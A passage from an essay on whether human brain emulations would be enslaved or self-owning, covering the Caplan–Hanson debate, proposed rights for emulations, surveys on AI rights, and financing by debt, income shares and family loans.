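Caplan is right that testing sets emulations apart from every earlier workforce. Once an owner has tested a few copies under threat, later copies can hide little of their ability. Human workers under coercion hide what they can do, because a good week's output becomes the next week's quota. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* gives the end of this "ratchet effect" as a likely reason why Russian farms became more productive after the serfs were freed in 1861. Olmsted's tobacco worker was hiding his ability in much the same way.

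This works for a task that repeats in the same form, such as checking a standard lease. Hanson replied to commenters on Econlib that in many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers, and testing one copy on Monday can't show what a different copy will have learned by next year. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, raised the problem of speed. If emulations run about a thousand times faster than people, a human owner who checks on them daily sees them once every three or four of their years, about as often as a shipowner once saw sailors on the longest voyages. An owner could put fast emulations in charge of the others, but those managers would need watching too.

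Hanson and Caplan disagree about what the rarity of pain in today's workplaces proves. Hanson's book argues that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, so it is probably not much use there. Caplan replied in his Econlib review that they don't use it because their workers would quit. He argued that employers used pain freely where quitting meant death, and that fear motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists, whose work was as complex as any. Caplan is right that present-day offices are poor evidence about workers who can't leave, and the example of Stalin's scientists also counts against a simple reading of Fenoaltea. But a firm that makes a dollar a year on each emulation can't afford to watch its workers as closely as a dictatorship racing to build its first atomic bomb can watch its physicists.

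Hanson also cited history, writing that slaves were usually a minority, about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that 10% was the share for the whole United States, and that the share in the South ranged from about 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. So slavery could supply most of a region's labour where the crops and the law both favoured it.

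Hanson is probably right that debt could replace ownership in many jobs, but this may be less of an improvement than it sounds. Barzel shows that if policing cost nothing, a free person who owed everything she could produce beyond her keep would work exactly as hard, and live exactly as poorly, as a slave. He thinks creditors in the past insisted on enslaving such borrowers because slaves were cheaper to police. A lender who can take repayments straight from an emulation's wages has little need to enslave her. She could remain legally free, but whether she was better off than a slave would depend on the size of the loan.

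Ownership may not determine how much pain emulations suffer. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued, without measurements, that if the threat of pain makes people more productive, free emulations in a competitive enough market would arrange to have pain inflicted on themselves or lose their places to others who did. One reply, also without measurements, was that thousands of years of farming put people under heavy pressure too, and that most wild animals are not in constant pain.

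Caplan's forecast looks strongest for short, repetitive tasks that short-lived copies could do from a single well-tested save, and Hanson's for long careers in which judgement matters. However, Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira give a reason why owners might want to keep the workers in those long careers. Which forecast would be right more often depends on the mix of jobs, which nobody knows. Opinion surveys can test Caplan's further claim that people would feel too little sympathy for emulations to protect them by law.

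### If AI does the work first

This debate depends on the assumption that somebody wants to buy an emulation's labour, and therefore that emulations arrive before AI that can do the same jobs. A reader of *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* on Overcoming Bias thought the order was wrong. In this reader's view, engineers would have to reproduce something like a hundred distinct brain regions correctly to upload a person, but need to understand only one or two to sell a useful product. Software built from such pieces might take over all economically important work before anyone had uploaded a whole human.

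By late 2026, events have supported the reader's view, although today's AI borrows much less from brain anatomy than the reader expected. Nobody has emulated a mouse, but firms already use AI systems for programming, office work and research that only people could do a few years ago.

If an AI can do a job cheaply, no one will pay an emulation more to do it. In Hanson's example, if an AI can do a year of the work for $5, an emulation that costs $10 to run for that year loses money even if it is paid nothing, so enslaving it would not help. Present estimates favor AI far more heavily. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a figure of 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips per emulation, so an owner would have to get more out of one human mind than out of all the AI that could run on those chips. Cheaper chips would not change this, because they would also make the AI cheaper.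 Changing it would require a way to run a brain with much less computation.

In a short assessment on Econlib, Caplan wrote that emulations would differ only modestly from other advanced AI, because people would choose robot-like humans to emulate. If he is right, a firm has little reason to buy an emulation, which somebody has to scan, test and threaten, when it can buy other AI instead.

Cheap AI would shrink the market for owned emulations, but it would also make ownership easier to enforce where it remained profitable. An AI overseer could read every page an emulation wrote, as fast as the emulation wrote it. This largely answers McCluskey's objection about distant owners and lowers the policing costs on which Barzel's argument rests.

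The remaining motives for owning an emulation have little to do with wages. Domar noted that slavery can persist after it is no longer profitable, because slaves bring their owners prestige or because a slave is more reliable than a hired man. Buyers of emulations might also want a particular person. A family might want a dead father back, a film studio might want a certain actor, and an intelligence service might want what a certain official remembers. A laboratory might want a human subject so it could run the same experiment ten thousand times from the same starting point, and somebody with a grudge might want a victim.

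An AI without any person's memories is a poor substitute for an emulation in most of these cases. None of them depends on the gap between a free worker's wage and the cost of running an emulation, so Hanson's remedy for hidden slavery, letting wages fall to subsistence, would not prevent them. The finding that workers in pain do careless work also won't deter an owner who wants a victim or a subject for experiments on pain.

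## What charters and surveys say about limits on mistreatment

Low wages do not protect an emulation whose owner wants a victim or a reusable test subject. The law could forbid such treatment but leave the owner's other powers intact, an arrangement called limited ownership. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and George Dvorsky have proposed protections that a legislature could adopt.

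### What an owner could do to an emulation

Causing pain is the obvious example of mistreatment. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg imagines pinching the tail of a laboratory rat, which squeals and runs off, and then using virtual reality gloves to do the same to a simulated rat. Animal research rules are strict about the first pinch, and he asks whether the second is as bad.

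An owner could also seriously harm an emulation without causing it pain. Sandberg worries about monotonous surroundings, endless hibernation, and damaged or disabled emulations. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Dvorsky reports Sandberg's warning that some emulations might have lives not worth living and be unable to tell anyone.

An owner can isolate an emulation with no effort, because it meets only the people the owner lets into its simulated world. Erasing an afternoon from its memory is also easy for anyone with an earlier save, who can restore the emulation from it. Adding a false memory of having agreed to something would be very hard, because it would take a much better understanding of the brain than copying one does. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza, who say that whoever runs such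 a world has "godlike powers" over its inhabitants and might be able to adjust their psychology directly.

Running an emulation slowly can also isolate it. At a thousandth of human speed, it would experience a calendar year as less than nine hours, and a 28-day deadline for complaining to a regulator as forty minutes.

A laboratory could start ten thousand runs from one saved state and frighten the emulation for a minute in each. This would add up to about a week of fear, though no run would remember more than a minute of it. The harm would count as trivial under a law based only on how badly each subject had suffered.

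### Sandberg's analogy and Dvorsky's seven rights

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals. According to the bioethics site BioEdge, the principle is that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original brain and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer and that nobody has an easy way to prove it. Evidence could still overturn the assumption. For example, if the simulated electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's, Sandberg would conclude that the simulation was not close at all.

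The principle gives an emulation only as much protection as its original has, which may be very little. Chomanski points out that the main American animal welfare statute excludes rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most. A legislature that fully accepted the analogy for human emulations would have reason to ban owning them, not just limit what owners may do, because the law forbids anyone to own a human being.

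Sandberg expects his virtual painkillers to work far better than drugs, because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. This clearly benefits an emulated mouse, but for a human emulation it is also an edit to her mind. An owner who learned to make such edits might go on to remove her boredom or her wish to leave.

For human emulations, Sandberg worries more about isolation. In a passage Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, he argues that human rights usually depend on interacting with other people and institutions, so an emulated person needs to be able to interact in real time. A very fast emulation would also be isolated by light-speed signal delays and the slowness of biological humans. Sandberg thinks emulations need at least "I/O rights" (input/output) to communicate within their own community. He says they also need access to the physical world, because it affects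 the virtual world far more than the reverse.

He also wants emulations to have strict privacy, and either ownership or legal protection of the hardware they run on, which he regards as in a sense their bodies. If an emulation fully owned its hardware, it would be hard for someone else to have limited ownership of the emulation, because someone who doesn't control the machine can't pause, copy or overwork the mind on it.

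Dvorsky's 2010 list, which he presented at a Harvard conference, has seven items in all. Each emulation would have:

1. protection against shutdown against its will;
2. protection against experiments;
3. full access to its own source code;
4. protection against changes to that code against its will;
5. a choice about whether to copy itself;
6. privacy, including the right to hide its mental states;
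7. self-determination.

Dvorsky later wanted to add Sandberg's right to run at real-time speed to his list, and in comments he also favoured a right to a body and senses. The list includes self-determination, which would end anyone's ownership of the emulation, so the full list describes something close to full autonomy.

Unlike the items on shutdown and code changes, the ban on experiments makes no exception for consent. Read literally, it would stop an emulated doctor from volunteering for a drug trial she designed herself.

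### Hanson's cost objection

Hanson replied in *Random Rights Are Bad*, on Overcoming Bias, with a comparison to restaurants. If a law required every prepared meal to come with unlimited free drinks, a waiter, cloth napkins and a window seat, food trucks would close and diners would have to pay for expensive restaurants. He argued that emulations would usually negotiate the terms of each new life with employers and landlords, so each feature the law requires would deny them the option of a cheaper life without it.

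Hanson's main example is speed. Running an emulation at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much per year, so if a year at human speed costs $10,000, a year at the slower speed costs about $10. A law that required human speed would multiply the slow emulation's costs by a thousand, and Hanson expects far fewer such emulations would exist as a result.

The factor of a thousand applies to calendar time, however. At either speed, $100 buys about three and a half days of experience, which the slow emulation spreads over ten years. If the law let her pause when she liked, she could run at human speed for 86 seconds a day and make the money last just as long, apart from the cost of storage. A compulsory minimum speed that applied only while she was running would therefore do much less damage than Hanson suggests, though it would still rule out jobs that need someone present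 all the time but thinking slowly.

A reader answered that emulations could waive these rights. Hanson had said that Sandberg's reasoning would forbid people to live in remote places or refuse a smartphone, and the reader replied that it forbids only forcing people to live in remote places. Waivers would allow most of the cheap lives, but the timing of the signature matters. A firm deciding whether to pay for a slow copy wants the waiver before the copy exists, so the original must sign it. If only the copy can sign, after she wakes up, she might refuse, and the firm would have to pay to run her at full speed.

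Other readers of the post objected that Hanson had confused negative rights, which protect people from interference, with positive rights, which entitle them to help or goods. Sandberg explains the distinction in *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*, a blog post about rights for people with implants. Hanson answered that a right to a body and to human speed obliges whoever creates the emulation to provide both. He is correct about those two, but his answer doesn't apply to a ban on torturing the emulation.

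The distinction is less clear for some other rights. Protection against shutdown requires somebody to keep paying for the electricity, even though it looks like a negative right. Access to the outside world costs little, but it would rule out secret work that an emulation might have accepted for good pay. Privacy could also lose her a job if the employer wanted to read her mental states to check her honesty.

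Hanson asks anyone who wants to limit people's options to explain why their case is an exception. One reader noted that diners have a long bill of rights covering bacteria, dangerous chemicals and dirty toilets, which health inspectors enforce. Those rules make sense because a diner can't see into the kitchen. Similarly, an emulation who accepts a new life can't see in advance what her host will do to her once she is running on his machine. Rules against secret abuse therefore meet Hanson's demand much better than rules about speed or scenery.

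Hanson also assumes that the emulation is the customer, but under limited ownership the owner picks the job, the speed and the surroundings, and keeps the savings from a cheaper life. Hanson conceded most of this in a sentence he added later, which says there are good reasons to stop anyone from forcing emulations to live lives they did not choose. His remaining objection is then that costly rules would lead owners to create fewer emulations. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether the lives would have been worth living, and the owner is a poor judge of that because he pays for them.

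### Complaints, hidden emulations and inspections

Chomanski takes his account of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if she needs something to flourish that only he can provide and that he can withhold at his discretion. An owned emulation depends on her owner in this way for electricity, everything she sees and hears, and any means of complaining about him.

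A ban on cruelty would therefore need either a guaranteed way for emulations to contact people outside or someone else to bring the case. If only officials could bring one, the emulation might not even be allowed to testify, much as courts in the American South generally refused to let slaves testify against white people.

Chomanski considers several kinds of official protector and doubts that any would work well. A state could license the creators of emulations, as some philosophers propose for parents, but interest groups might capture the licensing body. He cites studies in which mandatory reporting and child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. Ethics boards already review research on humans and animals, but there are no workable criteria for judging how well they do it.

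Chomanski himself prefers competition among protectors. Emulations would spend part of their earnings on private protection agencies, or choose which state to be citizens of, and could leave any protector that failed them. He admits that the scheme is only a sketch. His evidence that public agencies perform badly doesn't show that private ones would do better. An emulation under limited ownership also has no earnings to spend and can't leave.

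She would get more help from a remedy that Chomanski proposes for emulated cats and dogs, which can't sign contracts. Anyone with legal standing could sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. These plaintiffs would profit from abuse and might hope for more of it, so he suggests that companies selling liability insurance to owners could restrain both owners and plaintiffs.

None of this helps an emulation whose existence is a secret. Chomanski argues that a secret laboratory would need a lot of equipment and staff, that staff talk, and that investigators could watch for unusual energy use. One emulation would draw 10 to 40 megawatts before cooling, based on the earlier estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips per emulation and assuming about a kilowatt per chip. That is too much to hide in a garage, but it would not stand out in a large data centre, where ordinary AI work uses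 as much or more.

Running an emulation slowly would also help its owner avoid detection. That estimate allows for speeds of up to about five times real time, so at a thousandth of human speed the computation would need only a handful of chips, although the data would still fill petabytes of storage. Such a slow speed would be impractical for an owner who wanted quick results, but not for one who wanted revenge.

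An inspector who did reach the machine would find numbers changing in memory, and would have to work out that they represented a brain, that the brain was human, and whether it was suffering. The owner could also encrypt everything. Sandberg suggests encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware to protect emulations, but an owner who held the keys could use both to hide a captive equally well. In his post on cyborg rights, he asks how anyone could enforce sovereignty over their own body against spyware. Enforcement would be harder for an emulation, because a scanned mind is easier to spy on than a pacemaker.

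Inspectors would find some limits easier to check than others, at least for registered emulations. Hardware could log every save, restoration and change of speed without anyone having to judge how the emulation felt. A legislature that wanted to stop repeated experiments could cap the number of restarts from one saved state, and inspectors could check the log. To enforce a general ban on cruelty, however, they would need a theory of which brain activity hurts.

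### What surveys find

Caplan predicted that most people would not see emulations as human and so would not protect them by law. Emulations do not exist yet, but researchers have surveyed people about robots, AI programs and, in one case, digital copies of human brains.

For *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima, Kim and colleagues asked 1,270 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, how much they agreed with eleven statements, each proposing a right, such as "Robots should receive payment for their work." The researchers scored the answers on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Participants then read a few cards about legal personhood, for about a minute and a half on average, and answered again.

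| Right | Mean before the cards | Mean after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
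| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Together, the answers nearly describe limited ownership. Participants would let an owner choose the robot's work, keep its earnings and switch it off, but on average they would not let the owner be cruel to it. Even that protection scored barely above neutral, and it had less support when it was worded as a "right against cruel punishment or treatment". Lima and colleagues infer that people object to cruelty but don't think a right is a reasonable way to prevent it. In Hohfeld's terms, the participants would accept a duty on the owner more readily than a claim held by the robot.

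The cards that gave examples of non-human legal persons, such as companies and a river in New Zealand, raised the average score by 0.41. Cards about the limited rights of women, slaves and children raised it by only 0.13, although slavery is the comparison that writers on emulations use most. A campaigner for emulations might therefore persuade more people by talking about companies than about slavery. But the cards all leaned somewhat in favour of rights, as the researchers acknowledge, and no participants were shown arguments against them.

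Sentience, which Lima and colleagues left out of their statements, seems to matter a good deal. The Sentience Institute, a research group, surveyed 1,232 Americans in late 2021 for the first wave of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. About 82% agreed that the law or society should protect sentient AIs from people who intentionally inflict mental or physical pain on them, and 76% wanted these AIs protected from retaliatory punishment.

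Respondents in that wave also reported how much moral concern they felt for different kinds of AI. "Exact digital copies of human brains", the closest thing to emulations in any of these surveys, averaged 3.33, higher than at least some other kinds. For comparison, the survey's overall index of moral concern for AIs was 2.94 in 2024.

Concern about mistreatment does not necessarily mean support for rights. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI? (2024)*, which draws on the 2021 and 2023 survey waves, reports that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier surveys in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand generally found that only a minority favoured any legal rights for robots.

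In a nationally representative survey of 1,099 Americans, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports this result from the survey's newest published wave, run in November and December 2024. Support was 57% among 1,510 people who answered the same questions through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items, and the Prolific sample showed less moral concern for AI.

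That gap is a reason for caution about Lima and colleagues' figures, which also come from people recruited online. But they repeated the study with 164 people chosen to represent the American population, and that smaller group ranked the rights in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.86 before the cards. The order is probably more reliable than the scores.

A large majority say they would protect a sentient AI from deliberate pain, which counts against the strongest version of Caplan's claim. The answers fit his forecast better on everything else an owner might want, such as unpaid work and the power to delete. However, participants only had to agree with a statement, not pay for inspectors or give up a cheaper product. Some may also have been thinking of chatbots, because 17% of the representative sample in 2024 believed that sentient AI already existed.

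Survey respondents might answer differently about an emulation because, unlike anything they had in mind, it would have a name, a face in old photographs, and perhaps a widowed spouse or a child who could go on television and demand the emulation's release. A short-lived copy made from a stranger's scan, working in a language nobody nearby spoke, would be far less likely to receive such sympathy.

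## How debt or shares could finance a self-owning emulation

An emulation that owned herself would depend less on public sympathy, because nobody could legally treat her as property. But somebody would have to pay for her brain hardware before she had earned anything. She could borrow the money and start out in debt, or investors could provide it in return for a share of her earnings, which would divide ownership of her.

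### Borrowing the price of a brain

In Hanson's 1994 essay, the contract lawyer's copy could start life owing the price of her own brain and body. The lender could be anyone, including the original lawyer.

Suppose a copy costs $40 to create and $10 a year to run, the running cost in Hanson's later example, and she borrows the $40 at 5% interest. If she earns $14 a year, she has $4 left after running costs. In the first year, $2 of that pays the interest and $2 reduces the debt. The interest then shrinks a little every year, and she clears the loan in about 14 years. If she earns $12, the remaining $2 covers only the interest, so her debt stays at $40. If she earns $11, she can't cover the interest. The lender adds the shortfall to the debt, and after 14 years she owes about $60.

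Free copying pushes wages towards the $12 case. Lenders will finance another copy whenever she can earn more than $12, because that covers her running costs and their interest. Each new copy competes for the same work, so the wage falls until it reaches $12 and new copies are no longer worth financing. When founding debt finances the copies, the lowest sustainable wage therefore includes the interest. Copies who started early, at $14, might pay off their loans before the wage fell, but those who started at $12 never would, because they would have nothing left after running costs and interest.

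If every capable candidate insisted on $1 a year to spend on herself, the wage would stop falling at $13. A copy could then spend the dollar and stay in debt forever, or put it toward the loan and be out of debt in about 22 years. Hanson doubts wages would stay there for long. He expects investors to look for the few capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values, since they are the most likely to repay.

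Cheaper hardware could make an old debt harder to repay. If the price of creating a copy falls from $40 to $20, a newcomer needs only $1 a year for interest and can take a job that pays $11. An older copy who still owes $40 then sees her debt grow, even though she works as hard as before.

An emulation could pay off this debt by running faster, which a human debtor can't do. Suppose she rents her hardware and runs at double speed. At the $12 wage, she earns $24 per calendar year and spends $20 on running costs, while the interest is still $2. She clears the debt in 14 calendar years, which she experiences as 28. This doesn't work if the $40 mostly bought the hardware, because a faster brain would have needed a bigger loan. Hanson also expects interest rates to rise with the speed of emulations, so this may stop working as fast ones become common. At 10%, the interest would take the entire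 $4 she has left each year, and she could not reduce the debt.

Hanson wants a large part of emulations' wages to go to lenders because this could make ordinary humans better off overall. Human wages would fall, but humans could live on shares in the firms that lend to emulations. If that worked, most human voters would have a financial interest in keeping emulations in debt, and they would elect the legislators who write the bankruptcy law.

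### Selling a share of the surplus

Hanson's alternative to a plain loan was a joint investment, in which the lender shares more of the risk. Suppose investors pay the $40 in return for half of the copy's surplus for as long as she works. At a wage of $14 they receive $2 a year, a return of 5%. They value this as much as the loan, which would take her whole surplus but only for 14 years.

If the wage then falls to $12, the investors get $1, she keeps $1, and she has not defaulted. Each side has lost $1 a year, and the investors' stake is now worth about $20.

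| Wage | Surplus | Loan of $40 at 5% | What a half share pays investors | Share a new copy must sell to raise $40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $14 | $4 | Cleared in 14 years | $2.00 | 50% |
| $13 | $3 | Cleared in 22 years | $1.50 | 67% |
| $12 | $2 | Never cleared | $1.00 | 100% |
| $11 | $1 | Grows to $60 in 14 years | $0.50 | Impossible |

The last column shows the limits of this protection. Selling shares partly insures a copy against later falls in wages, but a copy created after wages fall has to sell a larger share of herself to raise the same $40. At $12 she has to sell her whole surplus, which leaves her no better off than the permanent debtor.

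Shares also weaken the reward for effort, since she keeps only 50 cents of every extra dollar she earns. A borrower earning $14 gets the full benefit of an extra dollar because it reduces her debt. But a borrower earning $11 who makes another 50 cents a year still can't cover her interest, so the lender takes all of it and she is no closer to being free. Debt therefore motivates mainly those borrowers who expect to pay it off.

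The economist Milton Friedman (1955) proposed similar contracts for students. A bank that lends money for a machine can seize the machine, he wrote, but a lender cannot seize and sell a graduate except in a slave state. Even there, the graduate's output would depend on her cooperation. Because many students would fail to repay, fixed loans would need very high interest rates. He suggested that investors buy a share of future earnings instead, so that gains from successful students would cover losses on the others. In the version he outlined for government, students would pay a percentage of whatever they earned above roughly what they would have made without the training.

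Friedman saw no legal obstacle to private contracts of this kind, although he said they were economically equivalent to buying part of someone's earning capacity "and thus to partial slavery". He still recommended them in the same essay, and thought they were rare partly because the public would irrationally condemn them.

For an emulation, the natural base is her running cost, so investors would share only what she earns above it. If they took half of her entire $14 wage, the remaining $7 would not cover her electricity. Friedman also noticed that earnings shares distort the choice of job. If a doctor chooses research over better-paid private practice, her investors get a share of her lower salary but not of her enjoyment, so everyone in the scheme has to pay a higher percentage.

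His argument against fixed loans is weaker for emulations, because a lender can seize the hardware and rent it to someone else. That gives the lender much of the security that lenders to students lack, so they might see little reason to accept a share instead.

American schools have since sold such contracts as income-share agreements. BloomTech, a coding school, signed more than 11,000 of them between 2017 and 2023. According to the *Consent Order* (2024) issued by the CFPB, the US regulator of consumer lending, graduates who earned over $50,000 in a related job paid 17% of their income until they had made 24 monthly payments or reached a cap of $30,000. The obligation ended after five years regardless. Those who completed their payments had paid about $24,000 on average for training that cost $20,000 if paid up front.

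A student who missed one required payment owed the whole $30,000 at once, so a contract that looked like a share became a debt as soon as she got into difficulty. Under a similar clause, an emulation who had sold half her surplus could still lose her hardware over one late payment.

BloomTech told students that it made money only when they did, but it often sold the agreements to investors soon after signing, so it was paid whether or not the students found work. It advertised that as many as 86% of its graduates got jobs, while it reported figures closer to 50% to investors. The CFPB permanently banned the company from consumer lending. A firm that created emulations could do much the same. It could promise the original that her copy would earn $14 and sell the copy's shares the next morning, before the copy learned that the going wage was $12.

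The distinction between founding debt and divided ownership may also matter less in law than in economics. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2021) against Better Future Forward, a non-profit that funded students, found that its income-share agreements "are loans and do create debt", although the paperwork stated the opposite in capital letters. Both orders were settlements, not court rulings, and the companies did not admit the findings. Both companies' contracts also capped the total payment and ended after some years, so a permanent, uncapped share in an emulation would look much less like a loan.

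These contracts can also work out reasonably well for those who sign them. Danan (2026), in *Income Share Agreements Return to Higher Ed*, says about two-thirds of the students in Purdue University's programme, which ran from 2017 to 2022, paid less than they would have on a comparable loan. Danan runs a company that sells employment data to colleges, so he stands to gain if such contracts return.

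### Votes over a life

None of these students gave investors a say in how they lived. *The Human-Capital-ist Firm* (Ellerman, 1997) treats the right to a corporation's net income and the right to control the corporation as separate, though both usually come with ownership. A founding contract could sell investors the right to net income without giving them control.

Mike Merrill of Portland, Oregon, sold both to some extent. In January 2008 he divided himself into 100,000 shares at $1 each. According to The Hustle's *The man who sold shares of himself*, twelve friends bought 929 of them in the first ten days. Merrill kept the other 99.1% but made his own shares non-voting, so anyone could have bought a majority of the votes for $465 at the offer price. facts.museum's *Meet the Man Who Sold His Fate to Investors*, a repost of a *Wired* article, adds that the shares paid a return only on profits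 from outside his day job. The voters therefore had almost no financial stake in advising him well.

Merrill first asked his shareholders about small things, such as whether to grow a winter moustache. Then he planned to move in with his girlfriend without asking them. The Billfold's *The Publicly Traded Man* (2013) quotes *Wired* on an old friend who was upset by this. The friend had paid $139 for 66 shares, which gave him 4.8% of the votes, while the girlfriend had 19 shares. After complaints like his, Merrill put his private life to the vote too. Shareholders narrowly rejected a vasectomy, with 55% against, and 86% voted to take control of his romantic relationships. In MyNorthwest's *Shareholders make life decisions for publicly-traded man*, he says they later voted on a break-up and bought out the woman's 200 shares as part of the settlement.

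Outsiders also became interested. Neatorama's *Meet the Man Who Went IPO* (2013) quotes *Wired* on takeover interest, share-price manipulation, and investors who wanted quick gains at the expense of Merrill's long-term wellbeing. But he likes the arrangement and credits his shareholders with getting him out of a desk job. *The Health of a Human Stock Market* counts more than 300 votes over 18 years.

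Merrill can ignore any of those votes. He writes on his website that there is no company behind the shares and that the ownership is "just a metaphor for trust". His experiment is good evidence of what shareholders ask for once they have votes, including how far their demands can spread, but it can't show what they would do if they could enforce the result, as investors could if the company hosting an emulation had to follow their instructions.

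Investors could profit from giving an emulation orders that harm her. Suppose one investor is entitled to half of her surplus, holds 60% of the votes, and also owns a law firm. He orders her to work for his firm at $11 when other firms would pay $14. His income from the shares falls from $2 to 50 cents, but his firm saves $3, so he gains $1.50 and she loses $1.50. Company law often restrains controlling shareholders from enriching themselves this way at the expense of the minority. An emulation would need at least as much protection, since she can't escape by selling her stake in herself.

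He might also order copies. Suppose hardware becomes so cheap that a second copy costs almost nothing, and the extra competition lowers the wage from $14 to $13. If he holds half of each copy's surplus, he now receives $3 a year in total instead of $2, while each copy keeps $1.50 instead of $2.

Investors who only want their $2 a year hardly need such powers. They would need to see her accounts, and perhaps to veto moves that would put her beyond the courts' reach. A legislature could allow these rights and ban the sale of votes on her work, treatment, copying or ending. Ellerman notes that the law already forbids some trades without asking whether they are efficient. He quotes the economist James Tobin's remark that any good second-year graduate student could prove that selling political votes benefits both buyers and sellers.

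### Lending to a whole copy family

Hanson suggests that a lender could refuse credit to the copy family of a deliberate defaulter, or could lend to the family as a whole. The law would have to permit both. To refuse credit, the lender must tell deliberate default from bad luck, but a family loan removes that need because the other members pay either way.

Yale University tried something close to a family loan in 1971, with Tobin's help. *The Yale Tuition Postponement Seminar* (Yale University, 1972) sets out the terms. For every $1,000 of tuition a student postponed, she would pay 0.4% of her income each year for up to 35 years. Everyone had to pay at least $29 a year per $1,000, enough to return the original sum over 35 years without interest. The whole group was responsible for the debt, so its members kept paying until they had covered those who didn't pay. A student could leave early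 by paying 150% of what she had borrowed plus interest.

At the seminar, the law professor Art Leff described this as a business of making small, unsecured loans to "people with only potential wealth", a phrase that would also fit most new copies. Students liked the plan at first. The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Plan Opens Option* (1971) reported that 1,350 of them, nearly a quarter of the university, borrowed about $1 million in the first term.

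Some of the roughly 3,300 borrowers in Yale's plan defaulted, and according to the Yale Daily News, richer members bought themselves out and left a heavier burden on the rest. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *The Yale Tuition Postponement Option* adds that students who expected low incomes tended to join, and those who expected high incomes stayed out. Yale also had trouble keeping track of graduates and getting them to disclose their incomes. It stopped offering the plan in the late 1970s. After years of complaints from alumni, it agreed in 1999 to end the payments early, in 2001.

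A copy family would avoid some of these problems. Its members have the same talents, so a lender that has watched the first thousand copies knows roughly what the next one will earn. A copy who disliked the terms would also find it hard to claim to have misunderstood them when the others had not.

Family liability works well against individual bad luck but fails when wages fall for everyone, a risk that copies with the same skills share. A Yale class contained future bankers and future schoolteachers, who would rarely all lose their incomes in the same year. A family of contract lawyers could all lose theirs if another family learned to do the work for less. If ten copies default in a family of a hundred who each owe $40 and earn $14, the other ninety can cover the missing interest for about 22 cents a year each. If each earns only $12, they have nothing to spare, and a single default puts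 the whole family in arrears.

Yale's buy-out clause would suit an emulation who had individually sold shares in herself. At 150% of the original $40, the buy-out would cost her $60. If she saved the $2 a year she keeps at a wage of $14 and earned 5% on it, she could buy out her investors in about 19 years. She would be free five years later than the borrower, but a fall in wages could not bankrupt her.

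### Bankruptcy

A human who goes bankrupt may lose her house and savings but keeps her body, whereas an emulation's lender will want the machine she runs on, which may be her main asset. Hanson expects evolution to favour emulations who mind eviction little more than they would mind forgetting a drunken evening, because an evicted copy loses only her experiences since she was last copied.

A court could reduce the debt instead. An emulation who earns $11 a year can pay $1 a year forever, which at 5% interest is worth $20 today. If the court cuts her debt from $40 to $20, the lender gives up only money it would never have collected from her. The lender will still object if it could evict her and rent the machine to a more productive emulation. To help her, the law would have to protect a running emulation's hardware from seizure, just as some bankruptcy laws let people keep the tools of their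 trade. Lenders would respond by charging more interest or financing fewer copies.

American regulators and legislators have been moving towards protecting students who sign income-share agreements. The 2021 order bars Better Future Forward from opposing students who ask a bankruptcy court to cancel their agreements. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 goes further. *OBF Section by Section*, from Senator Todd Young's office, says that payments could not exceed 20% of income, that students earning less than 250% of the poverty line for a single person would pay nothing, and that lenders could not collect directly from wages. Danan adds that borrowers could clear these debts in bankruptcy. The head of Better Future Forward, which sells these contracts, calls the bill "a strong step forward" in a statement published in *Houchin, Torres Introduce Bipartisan Outcomes-Based Financing for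 Students Act* (2026), from Representative Erin Houchin's office. LegiScan's *Outcomes-Based Financing (OBF) for Students Act* (2026) lists the House version as referred to committees.

These rules would affect emulations very differently. The 20% limit would be bearable, since it allows a payment of $2.40 from a wage of $12. But if the poverty line for an emulation is her running cost of $10, she would owe nothing until she earned $25. No lender would then finance a copy who would earn $14, let alone $12. The threshold protects American students without shutting down lending because many of them will earn several times what they need to survive. For emulations, it would effectively ban founding debt at low wages. A legislature might want such a ban because it would slow the copying that drives wages down, although emulations with savings could still pay for copies themselves.

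Even the students who did worst under Yale's plan or BloomTech's existed before they signed the contract and could have turned it down. A copy's loan pays for her existence, and she starts out remembering that she agreed to it. In some ways, her position is closer to older forms of bondage in which people worked off the price of a passage or of their own freedom.

### What a copy inherits

An indebted emulation who copies herself creates a second person who remembers signing for the loan. If each owed the full $40, the lender could collect it twice. If only the first owed it, she could hand her clients and savings to the copy and then go bankrupt. A better rule is that the two owe $40 between them and the lender may pursue either. This prevents both abuses, but it makes each liable for the other's share even if they never agreed to share the debt.

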